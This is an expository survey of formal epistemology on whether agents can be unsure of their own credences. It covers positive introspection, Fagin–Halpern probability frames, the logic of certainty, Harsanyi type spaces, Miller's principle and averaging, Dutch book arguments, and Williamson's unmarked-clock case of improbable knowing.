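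Fukuda's general result explains the example. It concerns, for each world w, the set of worlds where the agent believes every event at least as strongly as she does at w. Suppose there are finitely many events and the agent's degrees of belief meet two mild conditions: she never believes an event more strongly than something it entails, and if she is certain of two events, she is certain of their conjunction. Then the "at least" principle holds exactly when the agent at each world gives degree 1 to that world's set. With additive credences, the set for w contains only worlds with the same credence function as w, because a higher credence in φ would mean a lower credence in not-φ. Without additivity it can contain others. The silent world's set, for example, contains the ringing world, where Ann believes everything at least as strongly and some things more strongly.

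Samet's argument from exact positive introspection to negative introspection uses only the fact that an agent certain of one statement is certain of whatever it entails, so it does not depend on additivity. Ann's degrees meet this condition, but she lacks exact positive introspection. In the silent world her degree in "the alarm is ringing" is exactly 0, yet she gives degree 0 to the statement that it is exactly 0.

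### Knowing one's credences

An agent may be certain of its credences without knowing them. Fagin and Halpern study frames that assign two sets of worlds to each world. One contains the worlds that the agent's knowledge leaves open, and the other, the *probability space*, contains the worlds among which the agent distributes its probability. Three of their conditions relate these sets, and each makes an axiom true throughout the frame.

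| Condition | Requirement at every world w | Axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Every world in the probability space is open | If Kφ, then P(φ) = 1 |
| Uniformity | Every world in the probability space has the same space and function as w | If P(φ) ≥ b, then P(P(φ) ≥ b) = 1, and likewise for P(φ) < b |
| State-determined probability | Every open world has the same space and function as w | If P(φ) ≥ b, then K(P(φ) ≥ b), and likewise for P(φ) < b |

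Under consistency, the agent gives no probability to worlds it knows are not actual. Uniformity, which is essentially Samet's partition condition, makes the agent certain of its credences, while state-determined probability ensures that it knows them. A frame with both consistency and state-determined probability is also uniform, because every world in the probability space is open and every open world has the same probability function. The three-world example is consistent but satisfies neither of the other conditions.

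An example that Pacuit and Sack take from Fagin, Halpern and Mark Tuttle shows the difference between uniformity and state-determined probability. Kim receives a bit, 0 or 1, then tosses a fair coin and looks at the result. Ian sees neither the bit nor the result. Kim performs one action if the coin matches the bit (heads for 1, tails for 0) and another if it does not. How probable should Ian find a match?

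The obvious answer is 1/2, even though nothing in the story gives the bit a probability. Fagin and Halpern's framework allows a model in which the bit has none. At each of the four worlds, Ian's probability space contains just the two worlds where the bit has the same value as it does there, each with probability 1/2. The probability of a match is therefore 1/2 at all four worlds, so Ian knows this. The model is consistent and uniform. But Ian considers all four worlds possible, and they do not all have the same probability function, so probability is not state-determined.

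These probabilities make poor credences. If the bit is 1, the model assigns probability 1 to its being 1, although Ian has no idea what the bit is. If the probabilities were his credences, he would also be certain that he was certain of this, without knowing it. They make more sense as chances, which are fixed once the bit is fixed. State-determined probability is the more natural condition for an agent's credences, at least if the agent is supposed to know its own credences.

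Fagin and Halpern assume that the agent's knowledge divides the worlds into cells, and that the worlds compatible with what the agent knows at a given world are those in the same cell. Given consistency and state-determined probability, these are exactly the worlds where the agent has the same credences. State-determined probability makes the credences the same throughout a cell. Consistency makes them differ between cells, because a probability function shared by two cells would have to give probability 1 to both, and the cells have no worlds in common. The agent's credences therefore determine what it knows.

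Zhou (2014), in *Probability Logic for Harsanyi Type Spaces*, proves that although credences determine knowledge in this way, no formula about credences alone is equivalent to "the agent knows φ". For example, suppose the forecaster's low-pressure cell includes a snowy world of probability 0 in one frame, and a second frame lacks this world. At a rainy low-pressure world, every sentence about her credences has the same truth value in both frames, but it is only in the second that she knows it won't snow.

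Fukuda derives the cells instead of assuming them. Suppose an agent is certain of whatever it knows and knows its own credences. Suppose also that it had a prior probability function before it received its evidence, and that its prior for each event equals the average of the credences it might come to have in that event, weighted by the prior probability of having them. If there are countably many worlds, each with positive prior probability, then the agent's open worlds form cells, and its credences are its prior conditioned on the cell it is in.

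To see why, suppose that v has the same function as w but is not open at w. The agent at w knows that v is not actual, so it gives v probability 0, and it does the same wherever it has that function. Where it has a different function, it is certain that it has that different function, so it gives v probability 0 there too. The average credence in v is therefore 0, so v's prior probability is 0, contrary to the assumption that it is positive. All worlds with the same function as w are therefore open at w. Worlds with a different function are not open at w, because the agent knows its credences.

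Economists sometimes want to model an agent that does not know something and does not know that it does not know it, like Ann when the alarm is silent. Fukuda's assumptions rule out such an agent, so a modeller who wants one has to give up either the agent's knowledge of its own credences or one of the other assumptions.

### Which laws does certainty obey?

Being certain of one's certainties is a more limited achievement than being certain of all one's credences. Halpern studies it by treating "the agent is certain that" as an operator like "the agent knows that". If every world in the frame has the same probability function, certainty obeys the laws of a system that logicians call KD45, after the labels of its axioms:

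- K: an agent certain of φ, and certain that φ implies ψ, is certain of ψ.
- D: an agent is never certain of a contradiction.
- 4: an agent certain of φ is certain that it is certain of φ.
- 5: an agent not certain of φ is certain that it is not certain of φ.

The last two axioms hold because an agent with the same probability function at every world is certain of φ at all of them or at none, so the statement that it is certain of φ has probability 1 or 0. Halpern also proves that KD45 is *complete* for these frames, meaning that every law of certainty that holds in all of them follows from the axioms.

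KD45 omits the axiom T, which says that whatever the agent is certain of is true, so it allows the agent to be certain of something false at worlds of probability 0. If every world has positive probability, T also holds, and the resulting system is S5, a common logic for knowledge. Even when T fails, Halpern's results imply that the agent is certain of every instance of it. For example, the forecaster who is wrongly certain that it won't snow is also certain that if she is certain it won't snow, then it won't.

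A frame whose functions vary can have weaker laws. Certainty depends only on which worlds the agent gives positive probability, and Halpern shows that this relation between worlds plays the same role for certainty as openness does for knowledge. D always holds, because the agent must give some world positive probability. T holds if the agent always gives its own world positive probability, 4 if the relation is transitive, and 5 if it is Euclidean. Ann's probabilities satisfy T and 4 but not 5, which gives the system S4. In the three-world example, T holds but 4 and 5 do not.

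An agent can be perfectly introspective about its certainties and still be unsure of its other credences, because these laws don't depend on how large the positive probabilities are. Suppose an agent glimpses a coin that has landed. If it landed heads, the agent has credence 0.9 in heads, and if it landed tails, the agent has credence 0.9 in tails. Either way, the agent gives both possibilities some probability, so it is certain only of what is true in both, and its certainties obey all the laws of S5. But if the coin landed heads, the agent gives probability 0.1 to its credence in heads being 0.1 rather than 0.9.

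### Why game theorists assume introspection

Harsanyi's models apply to games such as auctions. A bidder may not know how much a painting is worth to her rival. His bid depends partly on what he believes about her, so she needs beliefs about his beliefs, including his beliefs about hers. Zhou describes two ways to model this. The first is to write out the whole hierarchy of beliefs about the painting, beliefs about those beliefs, and so on, but the result is too complicated to work with. The second, Harsanyi's, gives each player a probability function at every world, or *state*. These functions determine the whole hierarchy. Game theorists call each function the player's *type* at that state, and the whole structure a *type space*.

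This construction does not make players certain of their own types. Heifetz and Mongin, in *The Modal Logic of Probability*, axiomatise type spaces without an introspection principle and treat introspection as a possible further postulate. Harsanyi did require players to be certain of their own types. In a *Harsanyi type space*, every player at every state gives probability 1 to the set of states where she has her actual type, so the space is a partition model for each player separately. The game theorist Robert Aumann formulated the condition slightly differently, requiring that, for each event, a player give probability 0 to the set of states where her credence in that event differs from her actual credence. Zhou shows that the two conditions are equivalent if a countable collection of events generates the rest.

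Zhou proves that adding two introspection axioms to a system for reasoning about probability gives a system whose theorems are exactly the sentences true in every Harsanyi type space. The axioms are the "at least" principle and its negative counterpart, though the negative axiom is redundant by the argument from φ and not-φ.

One reason to assume introspection is that a type stands for a player's private information, and her strategy is a plan for what to do given each type she might have. A bidder who plans to bid high if she is optimistic and low if she is not can follow this plan only if she can tell how optimistic she is.

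The assumption also simplifies many nested statements about a single agent's own credences, because an introspective agent's probability for any statement about its own credences is 0 or 1. Halpern's weatherman statement, P(P(rain) ≥ 1/2) < 1/3, amounts to P(rain) < 1/2 if both probabilities belong to one introspective agent. Similarly, a credence of at least 0.7 in "it will rain, and my credence in snow is at least 0.2" amounts to a credence of at least 0.7 in rain and a credence of at least 0.2 in snow.

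Zhou shows precisely how introspection simplifies the description of an agent, using a language with finitely many basic sentences and finitely many probability thresholds. For a single introspective agent, a complete description of its credences about the basic facts determines its credences about its own credences, at every level of nesting. There are therefore only finitely many complete descriptions of such an agent. With two introspective agents, there are as many complete descriptions as there are real numbers, and all the extra complexity comes from what the agents believe about each other.

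Introspection also matters for predicting how people play games. An action is *strictly dominated* if another action does better whatever the other players do. Suppose we remove every strictly dominated action, then any that become dominated in the smaller game, and so on until no dominated actions are left. According to a standard result in game theory, common belief in rationality is supposed to lead players to choose only the actions that remain. Players have common belief in something if they all believe it, all believe that they all believe it, and so on. But common belief can be false, and a player might believe herself rational when she isn't.

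Fukuda's paper on games shows how introspection connects believing oneself rational with being rational. Whether a player is rational depends on how her action relates to her beliefs. If she reasons consistently and is certain of both her action and her beliefs, then she is rational whenever she believes she is. Common belief in rationality is then enough to ensure that players choose only actions that survive elimination.

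The players do not have to be certain of each other's beliefs in the same way, and it would be drastic to assume that they are. Fukuda proves that if players' beliefs are always true, they can be commonly certain of how everyone's beliefs depend on the state only if they all believe the same things at every state. A bidder in such a model could not have any private information about what the painting was worth to her.

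## Can an agent be unsure of its own probabilities and still be coherent?

In a probability frame, an agent's credences obey the laws of probability at every world, whether or not the agent can tell what they are. If coherence requires only this, the agent at x in the three-world example is coherent, even though it is certain of p and assigns a probability of only 1/2 to being certain of it. Some critics also require an agent's credences to fit its opinions about those credences, and others point out that a bookmaker could take money from an agent like the one at x.

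Samet reports that Skyrms and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey both rejected positive introspection but kept a weaker requirement called *averaging*. It requires an agent's credence in φ to equal the mean of the credences it thinks it might have, weighted by how probable it finds each. Suppose you give probability 1/4 to your credence in rain being 0.6, 1/2 to its being 0.7 and 1/4 to its being 0.8. Averaging then requires your credence to be 0.7. An agent with positive introspection automatically satisfies averaging, because it gives probability 1 to its actual credence.

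Several credences in φ may seem possible to an agent without introspection, which raises the question of what makes one of them its real credence. Samet thinks the most natural answer is that the real one is the mean of the others.

The three-world example violates averaging at all three worlds. At x, the mean for p is 5/6, but the credence is 1. At y, the mean is 13/18 and the credence is 2/3, or 12/18. At z, the mean is 7/12 and the credence is 1/2.

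The example also violates *Miller's principle*, which says that the probability of φ, conditional on P(φ) being r, is r. The agent's credence in p is 2/3 only at y, where p is true. So at x or y, the agent gives p probability 1 conditional on its credence in p being 2/3. This condition implies that the agent is at y, which it did not know when it formed its credences.

### What averaging requires

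Samet proves three theorems about finite frames. If averaging holds at every world, the agent is certain that it has positive introspection (Theorem 3), and the frame must have a particular structure, described below (Theorem 4). Averaging holds throughout a frame if and only if Miller's principle does (Theorem 5).

Skyrms had already proved half of the last theorem, that Miller's principle implies averaging. An agent's credence in φ is the sum, over all values r, of its probability for φ given P(φ) = r times its probability that P(φ) = r. By Miller's principle, the first factor is r, so the sum is the mean of the possible values of P(φ), weighted by their probabilities, as averaging requires.

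The other results come from treating the frame as a *Markov chain*, a process that moves at random between states, with chances that depend only on the current state. Here the states are worlds, and a token at any world w moves to world v with the probability that the agent at w gives to v. Suppose the token's starting world is chosen at random using the agent's probabilities at w, and the token then moves once. The chance that it ends up in a given set of worlds is the mean, under those probabilities, of the credences in that set that the agent at w thinks it might have. By Averaging, this mean equals the agent's credence in the set at w, so the move leaves the token's probability distribution unchanged. Such a distribution is called *invariant*.

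In a finite chain, some worlds may be *transient*, which means that the token eventually leaves them for good. The remaining worlds form closed classes. Once the token enters a class it never leaves, and it keeps returning to every world in it. Two standard facts about Markov chains then settle the structure of the frame:

- An invariant distribution gives transient worlds probability 0, since any probability there would drain away.
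- Each closed class has exactly one invariant distribution of its own.

If w is in a closed class, the agent at w gives no probability to worlds outside it, so its function must be the class's one invariant distribution. The agent has this same function at every world in the class, so the class is a cell of the kind found in partition models, and positive introspection holds there. If w is transient, the agent's function at w is a weighted mixture of the closed classes' functions. Either way, the agent gives probability 1 to worlds where it is introspective, which is Theorem 3. Samet calls these frames *almost-partition models*.

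In the three-world example, the token can get from any world to any other, so there is only one class. Its invariant distribution gives 2/7 to x, 3/7 to y and 2/7 to z, and the agent doesn't have this function at any of the three worlds. To satisfy averaging, the agent would need the same function at all three, and it would then be perfectly introspective.

The theorems assume that averaging holds at every world, and this matters. Take three new worlds, d, e and f, where the agent has these probabilities:

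| World | Probability of d | Probability of e | Probability of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| e | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| f | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

At d, averaging holds for every sentence. For example, the agent's credence in being at e is 1/3, and it thinks this credence is equally likely to be 1/3, 2/3 or 0, which average 1/3. Yet it gives probability 2/3 to having credences other than its actual ones. At e, averaging fails, because the agent's credence in being at e is 2/3 but its expected value for that credence is 5/9. Miller's principle fails even at d, because conditional on its credence in being at e being 2/3, the agent is certain that it is at e.

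An agent can satisfy averaging and still be unsure what its credences are, but only if it also thinks it may be violating averaging. This is uncomfortable for anyone who holds that rationality requires averaging, since the agent would have to suspect that it is irrational.

### Wrongly certain of being introspective

Almost-partition models allow one kind of failure. Suppose a frame has three worlds, s, t1 and t2. At t1 the agent is certain that it is at t1, and at t2 it is certain that it is at t2. At s it assigns probability 1/2 each to t1 and t2, and 0 to s. Let φ be true only at t1.

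At s, the agent's credence in φ is 1/2, but the agent is certain that this credence is either 0 or 1. It resembles someone who is sure she remembers whether she locked the door but in fact gives each possibility equal probability. Positive introspection fails badly here, because the agent gives probability 0 to having the credence it has.

Averaging still holds, since half of 1 plus half of 0 is 1/2. Miller's principle also holds. Conditional on its credence in φ being 1, the agent is certain that it is at t1, where φ is true, and conditional on its credence being 0, it is certain that it is at t2, where φ is false. The remaining case, a credence of 1/2, has probability 0, so the principle doesn't apply to it. The calculation is the same for any other sentence, because at t1 and t2 the agent is certain of every truth.

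This contradicts a theorem in Halpern's preliminary report on knowledge and certainty, written around 1990. According to the theorem, Miller's principle holds in a frame if and only if the frame is uniform, which means that the agent never gives positive probability to a world where its probability function is different. The frame with s is not uniform, because the agent at s gives 1/2 to t1, where its function is different. Halpern states the principle for intervals of values, not only single values, but it holds for intervals here too.

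Half of the theorem is right, since Miller's principle holds in every uniform frame. The other half needs an extra condition, for example that for every world, there is some world at which the agent gives it positive probability. This rules out transient worlds. Halpern's *Errata* (1999) later corrected the journal version of the paper, and the works it cites, one by Gaifman and three by Samet, suggest that the correction concerned this theorem. For finite frames in general, Samet's characterisation is the correct one.

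The correction also affects the logic of certainty. Halpern concluded that KD45 is the logic of certainty for agents that satisfy Miller's principle. But at s the agent is not certain of φ and gives probability 1/2 to being certain of it, which axiom 5 of KD45 forbids.

The agent at s can satisfy Miller's principle while failing at introspection only because it has ruled out its own state of mind. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, considers a version of the principle that conditions on the agent's whole probability function instead of on one credence. If P is the agent's actual function, then conditional on its function being P, its probability for any sentence must equal the probability P assigns to that sentence. Given that its function is P, the agent is certain of the sentence "my function is P", so P must assign that sentence probability 1. The argument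 works whenever the agent gives its actual function positive probability, since otherwise it cannot condition on having that function.

Zollman and Dorst (2024) claim in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, without this restriction, that anyone who satisfies Miller's principle for all propositions must be introspective. The agent at s is a counterexample. With the restriction, their claim is true in finite frames. It then leaves very little of the middle position, because an agent that satisfies Miller's principle and does not wrongly exclude its actual credences is certain of them.

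### Is Miller's principle worth keeping?

Roush paraphrases the principle as saying that your having a credence is not a reason for you to have a different one. Some evidence about oneself seems to provide such a reason, although the principle sounds hard to deny. Suppose a witness learns that when she is 90 per cent confident of an identification, she is right only 70 per cent of the time. On the supposition that her credence in this identification is 0.9, it seems sensible for her to give it probability 0.7. Roush defends a rule with this result: if you suppose both that your credence in a claim is x and that claims you believe to degree x have an objective probability of y, your conditional credence in the claim should be y.

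Spohn is unpersuaded by related counterexamples from the philosopher David Christensen. He thinks they depend on an ambiguity, because the outer probability incorporates information about the inner one and so the two may differ. But for an agent without introspection, they can differ without any ambiguity. The agent at x has a single probability function, and supposing that it has a particular credence in p gives it information it lacked.

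### A separate expert

Being unsure of someone else's probabilities is less of a problem than being unsure of one's own. In Gaifman's theory, as Halpern describes it, the agent has the same probability function P at every world, while an expert's function Q varies from world to world. The agent is therefore certain of its own probabilities and unsure only of the expert's.

Gaifman's version of Miller's principle is stronger than P(φ | Q(φ) = r) = r, because the agent's conditional probability for φ must still be r when the agent also supposes other facts about the expert's credences, such as that the expert gives snow a probability of 0.2. According to Halpern, Gaifman proves that this principle holds if and only if the agent is certain that the expert is certain of his own probability function.

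The equivalence as stated omits the condition that the agent's credences must be a weighted average of the functions it thinks the expert might have. Suppose the expert gives rain probability 1/2 at every world and is certain that he does, while the agent gives rain 0.9. The agent is certain that the expert is introspective, but its probability for rain, conditional on the expert's being 1/2, is 0.9, not 1/2. If the agent meets the averaging condition and is certain that the expert is introspective, the principle follows, because learning the expert's function takes the agent to exactly that function.

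The three-world example shows why the expert must be introspective. If he were at y, he would give p a credence of only 2/3. Anyone who learned that this was his credence could work out that he was at y, and so that p was true. Under Samet's Theorem 3, an agent that treats itself as the expert must also be introspective.

Miller's principle with two functions also helps describe how people learn. A glimpse of a cloth in poor light may raise your credence that it is green to 0.7 without making you certain of anything about the cloth. Roush explains that Skyrms could still describe this as conditioning on the fact that your new credence is 0.7.

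### Can a bookmaker exploit the agent?

At x, the agent gives probability 1/2 to the statement "my credence in p is 1". It will therefore sell for 0.50 a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. The statement is true at x, so the agent pays out 1 and loses a net 0.50. A bookmaker who knows only the agent's credences can be sure of this profit.

Roush attributes this kind of argument to Soshichi Uchii, who used it in 1973 to defend both positive and converse introspection. The argument for the converse principle is that an agent certain of having a credence it does not have will pay 1 for a worthless ticket.

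Roush replies by comparing the case to a tossed coin that you haven't seen. If it has landed heads and you give heads probability 1/2, a bookmaker who has looked at it can win money from you, but this shows that you are ignorant of the result, not that you are irrational. Bets show irrationality only if they lose however things turn out. These bets don't meet that condition because, as far as the agent at x can tell, it could be at y, where the ticket would pay nothing and the agent would keep the 0.50.

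Uchii counts only the worlds where the agent has its actual credences. Roush thinks this is right for a bet on rain, because the agent's credence in rain determines the price it accepts. But when the bet is about the agent's credence in p, the price depends on a different credence, its credence in "my credence in p is 1". Holding its credence in p fixed as well assumes the answer to the question it is betting on.

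More generally, a bookmaker without extra information cannot choose bets in advance, from the prices the agent accepts at its actual world, that guarantee a loss at every world the agent thinks it might be in. At any world, the agent's credences are an ordinary probability function. Under that function, every bet the agent considers fair has an expected profit of 0, and so does any list of such bets. A list that lost money at every world to which the agent gives positive probability would have an expected profit below 0, so it could not consist only of bets the agent considers fair.

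A more elaborate set of bets seems to get round this by exploiting the violation of Miller's principle. At x, the agent gives p probability 1 conditional on its credence in p being 2/3, and it gives that condition probability 1/2. Applied to these numbers, the argument that Roush discusses uses three transactions:

1. The agent pays 1 for a ticket that pays 1 if p is true. The bookmaker refunds the price if the agent's credence in p is not 2/3.
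2. The agent pays 1/12 for a ticket that pays 1/6 if its credence in p is 2/3.
3. If the agent's credence in p is 2/3, it sells the bookmaker a ticket on p for 2/3.

If the agent's credence is 2/3, it loses 1/3 on the first and third transactions together, whether or not p is true. It wins 1/12 on the second, for a total loss of 1/4. If its credence is anything else, it loses only 1/12.

But the agent would not accept all three in any world. It would sell a ticket on p for 2/3 at y but not at x, where its price is 1. It would pay 1/12 for the second ticket at x but not at y, where it gives the condition only 1/3. Roush makes part of this complaint, that violating the principle does not settle the agent's credence in φ, so the third price does not have the same standing as the others. At x, the agent loses 1/12 on a bet about its own credence, as it did in Uchii's argument.

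Roush proposes a different rule, *No Gratuitous Interference*, for people who may be wrong about their beliefs. It says that P(φ | P(φ) = x) = P(φ), provided the agent has no views about other probabilities that bear on φ. The idea is that merely having a credence is no reason to have that credence or a different one. Suppose your credence in rain is 0.7, but you think it is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.7. Under Roush's rule, you still give rain 0.7 on the supposition that your credence is 0.6. Your credence of 0.7 violates averaging, which would require 0.65.

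Roush argues that a person who follows this rule is safe from sure loss however mistaken she is about her beliefs. But she was already safe against bets that the bookmaker fixes in advance. And if he can see her credences before he chooses his bets, he can still guarantee her a loss by buying a ticket from her on "my credence in rain is 0.7" for 0.50. The rule makes a difference only if he may use her credence in rain to decide whether to trade tickets on rain, but not to decide whether to trade tickets on her credence. Nobody has given a good reason to judge rationality by bets restricted in this way.

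### What may the bookmaker know?

The dispute is about what the bookmaker may know. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, describes a common answer and finds it in the work of the philosopher Peter Milne. Whether someone is coherent depends only on her credences, so we imagine a bookmaker who knows all her credences and nothing else. Milne counts a bet on her own credence as a sure loss because the bookmaker's information rules out every possibility in which the claim about her credence has a different truth value.

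Mahtani thinks this answer wrongly classifies some people as incoherent. Charlotte's credence that London is a capital city is 0.75, but she is only 80 per cent confident that this is her credence. She will therefore sell for £0.80 a ticket that pays £1 if her credence is 0.75, and the bookmaker knows from the spreadsheet that she will lose £0.20. Mahtani thinks her uncertainty is no more incoherent than being unsure of your blood group or whether you are in love.

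Mahtani's alternative is modelled on the definition of logical inconsistency. A set of sentences is inconsistent if no interpretation of its non-logical words makes all of them true. Mahtani proposes that a person is incoherent only if she would accept bets that lose money under every interpretation of the sentences she is betting on. Someone who gives 0.6 to "all whales are mammals" and 0.5 to its negation will pay £1.10 for two tickets, exactly one of which pays £1, and so will lose £0.10 whatever "whales" means. Charlotte's bet does not lose money under every interpretation. If "credence" meant half of what it normally means, she would have a "credence" of 0.375 that London is a capital, so the ticket would be worthless and she would keep the £0.80.

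Mahtani's proposal depends on treating "credence" as a non-logical word. Logicians often hold the meaning of "necessarily" fixed when they ask which sentences are valid, and a defender of introspection could ask them to hold the meaning of "my credence is" fixed too. The proposal therefore gives a principled way to count Charlotte as coherent, but it will not persuade someone who already thinks introspection is part of the logic of belief.

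Zollman and Dorst look instead at what the agent could be expected to know. They think the usual rule, that the bookmaker must not know more than the agent, is too generous to the agent. If someone stares at a coin that has landed heads and does not change her credence, it would be strange to stop the bookmaker from looking too. They conclude that the agent and the bookmaker should have the same evidence and the same cognitive limits, so that nobody counts as incoherent for failing to solve a problem that is beyond her.

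It then matters whether the agent's own credences are part of its evidence. If the agent at x could notice that it is certain of p, its doubt would be like that of the person staring at the coin. Betting can give the agent this information even when introspection does not. Suppose the agent posts a price for tickets on p and knows that its posted prices always match its credences. It posts a price of 1 at x and nowhere else, so when it sees that price it can work out that it is at x, and it is no longer unsure of its credence.

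Zollman and Dorst develop this into a dilemma, using an agent much like Ann with her alarm. A coin is about to land. If it lands heads, the agent will be certain of heads. If it lands tails, the agent's credence in heads will stay at 1/2, but it will be unsure what that credence is. Its credence in heads is now 1/2, but its expected later credence is 3/4. If the agent reliably acts on its credences and knows this, then either the prices it sets correct the mismatch or a bookmaker who responds to those prices can exploit it. A bookmaker who must commit in advance to a list of bets and prices cannot exploit it.

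They contrast this with an agent that has the same expectations but will always be introspective. If the coin lands tails, this agent will start to take seriously a possibility that it now rules out, in which the coin landed heads but the agent did not become certain of heads. All three of the bookmakers they consider can exploit this instability, including the one who commits himself in advance. The bookmaker argument is therefore stronger against an agent that will arbitrarily change its mind than against one that cannot tell what it thinks.

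An agent can remain unsure of its own credences only if it thinks its actions are an unreliable guide to them. Zollman and Dorst suggest that people's actions may in fact be unreliable in this way, and cite a "sampling" model from cognitive science in which credences influence actions without fully determining them. They do not know how to define a sure loss for such an agent. Until someone does, the betting argument can't clearly show whether the agents most likely to lack introspection are coherent.

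### How people know their own credences

Dogramaci (2016), in *Knowing Our Degrees of Belief*, asks how people know anything about their credences. A traditional answer, associated with David Lewis, is that we can infer them from our behaviour and circumstances, just as we infer other people's. Dogramaci objects that, under the mathematical results behind this approach, we can derive a unique set of credences from someone's choices only by assuming that her credences obey the laws of probability. Without that assumption, even if we knew all her preferences and how much she values each outcome, we could tell only which things she believes more strongly than others. Our imaginary bookmaker has the same problem if he has to infer credences from bets.

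Dogramaci prefers to say that people introspect their credences, though not by measuring a feeling of conviction. Ramsey had pointed out that we often have no feeling about the things we are surest of. Dogramaci starts from the philosopher Gareth Evans's observation that if someone asks whether you believe there will be a third world war, you answer by thinking about world affairs, not by examining your mind. Likewise, if you conclude that there will probably be a war, you can infer that you have a high credence in it. The inference relies on a theory of language in which "probably" expresses a high credence without describing one.

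Inner speech can provide similar evidence. The philosopher Peter Carruthers doubts that people have any direct access to their beliefs, but he allows that they have access to what they say to themselves. If you catch yourself thinking "there'll probably be a war", that is some evidence of your credence, though Carruthers warns that motives can distort inner speech, as they can other behaviour.

More elaborate phrases, such as "a third as likely as", reveal more about a person's credences. Someone who judges that a die is a third as likely to land on 2 as on an even number, and judges the same of 4 and 6, can infer that her credences in 2, 4 and 6 add up to her credence in an even number. But Dogramaci has no account of how people could check such sums when the credences do not divide neatly. For example, it is unclear how you would know that your credence that either the home team or the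 visitors will win equals the sum of your credences in each team's winning.

If Dogramaci is right, people know their credences about as precisely as ordinary language can express them. They can tell "very likely" from "roughly fifty-fifty", but not 0.70 from 0.71. They would then nearly always fail positive introspection for exact values, even if they were neither careless nor self-deceived.

Spohn draws a different conclusion from the same limitation. He regards beliefs as conscious states, like pains, and says that if he does not know his precise probabilities, he does not have them. On this view, the limitation counts against the assumption that people have precise credences, not against introspection. On Ramsey's view, someone who would accept every bet on rain at odds up to 0.70 and refuse every bet above that has a precise credence, even if she cannot say where she would stop. The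 disagreement is therefore about what a credence is, and no betting argument will settle it.

Roush's example of implicit bias is harder for Evans's method to handle. A biased employer who asks herself whether women are less competent will sincerely answer no and wrongly infer that she gives the claim no credence. Roush argues that such an employer may do better to stay unsure of her own credence, because doubt gives her a reason to take precautions, such as removing names from applications.

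Roush illustrates this with made-up payoffs that add together the value of choosing well, a deduction for taking precautions, and a small gain or loss for being right or wrong about oneself.

| | She is unbiased | She is biased |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that she is unbiased | 4 | −3 |
| Unsure, so she takes precautions | 1 | 3 |

With these numbers, doubt has the higher expected payoff if the probability that she is biased is more than 1/3. But it does no better than accurate self-knowledge, because an employer who knew for certain that she was biased would take the same precautions, and one who knew that she was not could safely skip them.

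## Do limits on discrimination make introspection fail?

An agent can be unsure of its own probabilities without being biased or self-deceived. According to Williamson, imperfect eyesight is enough to cause this uncertainty. In his example, an agent reasons perfectly but cannot see exactly where the hand of a clock is pointing. As a result, she can know something even though her own evidence makes it almost certain that she doesn't know it. He calls this *improbable knowing*.

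Older arguments for a similar conclusion relied on disputed cases. In one, an examinee thinks he is guessing the answers to questions on English history, but he gets them right because of lessons he has forgotten. Some philosophers say he knows the answers, although his evidence makes it very unlikely that he ever had such lessons. Others disagree. Williamson wanted a case that avoided this dispute.

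### Probability given everything one knows

Williamson identifies a person's evidence with the whole of what she knows. She starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over worlds that takes no account of her evidence. If R(w) is the set of worlds her knowledge leaves open at w, the evidential probability of p at w is her prior conditioned on R(w):

P_w(p) = Prior(p and R(w)) / Prior(R(w))

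If she knows p, then p is true throughout R(w), so p has evidential probability 1. Williamson usually gives every world the same prior weight, so that nobody can attribute his results to an odd prior.

The KK principle fails in such a model exactly when the relation "open at" is not transitive. Suppose x is open at w and y is open at x, but y is not open at w. Let p be true at exactly the worlds open at w. The agent knows p at w. She does not know p at x, because y is open at x and p is false at y. Since x is open at w, she does not know at w that she knows p.

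Conversely, if she knows p at w without knowing that she knows it, then at some world x open at w she does not know p, so p is false at some world y open at x. But p is true at every world open at w, so y is not open at w.

This result also applies to probability in a finite model with a uniform prior, where every world is open at itself. If p is false at any open world, P(p) is less than 1, so the agent knows p if and only if P(p) = 1. The KK principle is therefore equivalent to positive introspection for probability 1: if P(p) = 1, then P(P(p) = 1) = 1.

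KK does not guarantee introspection for lower probabilities, as the example of Ann and her alarm showed, so even a complete defence of KK would not rule out agents like her.

### Knowing with probability m/n

Williamson's three-world example generalises to any fraction m/n between 0 and 1. The general model has m copies of x, n − m copies of y, and a single z. All the copies of x and y are open to each other. World z and the copies of y are open to each other, but z is not open at any copy of x. The proposition p is true everywhere except at z.

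At any copy of x, the n open worlds are the copies of x and y, and p is true in all of them, so the agent knows p. At a copy of y she doesn't know p, because z is open. So at a copy of x, "I know p" is true in only m of the n open worlds and has probability m/n, even though she knows p.

In a model with one x, 99 copies of y and one z, the agent knows p at x, but the probability there that she knows p is 1/100. That probability is 1/101 at each copy of y and 0 at z, so it is at most 1/100 at every world. She therefore knows that it is at most 1/100, knows that she knows this, and so on without end.

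### The unmarked clock

This model shows that improbable knowing is consistent. To argue that it could really happen, Williamson describes a clock with a blank dial and one hand, which can point to any of n evenly spaced positions. An observer looking from some distance can rule out every position more than h steps from the true one, and no others. So the most she knows about the hand is that it lies in an interval of 2h + 1 positions centred on its true position.

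She knows that the hand is in that interval only if it is at the exact centre. If it were one step further round, the positions open to her would also shift by one step, and one of them would lie outside the original interval. So she knows the claim in only one of the 2h + 1 open worlds, and the probability that she knows it is 1/(2h + 1).

For h = 10 this is 1/21, or just under 5 per cent. Suppose the dial has 720 positions, one for each minute of a twelve-hour cycle, and the hand is at 4:00. The observer knows that the time is between 3:50 and 4:10. If it were 4:01, she would not know this, because she could not rule out 4:11. If we divide each minute into ten positions without changing her eyesight, h becomes 100 and the probability falls to 1/201.

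Low figures like these arise only for claims near the limit of what she can see. She also knows that the time is between 3:45 and 4:15, and she would know that at any time from 3:55 to 4:05, so the probability that she knows it is 11/21. She is certain that she knows the time is between 3:40 and 4:20. Each further level of knowledge widens the interval by another ten minutes on either side. At the 36th level, the interval covers the whole dial, so she has no knowledge of the hand's position at that level.

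A real observer would not know her own margin of error exactly, but Williamson argues that introspection still fails. Suppose her margin at 4:00 is h and, on her evidence, is as likely to be larger than h as smaller. If it is larger, she does not know the interval claim. If it is exactly h, the probability that she knows the claim is below 1/2, as before. Even if she always knew the claim when the margin was smaller, the total probability that she knows it could not exceed 1/2. If the margin varies only slightly, that probability may still be close to 0.

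### When Miller's principle fails

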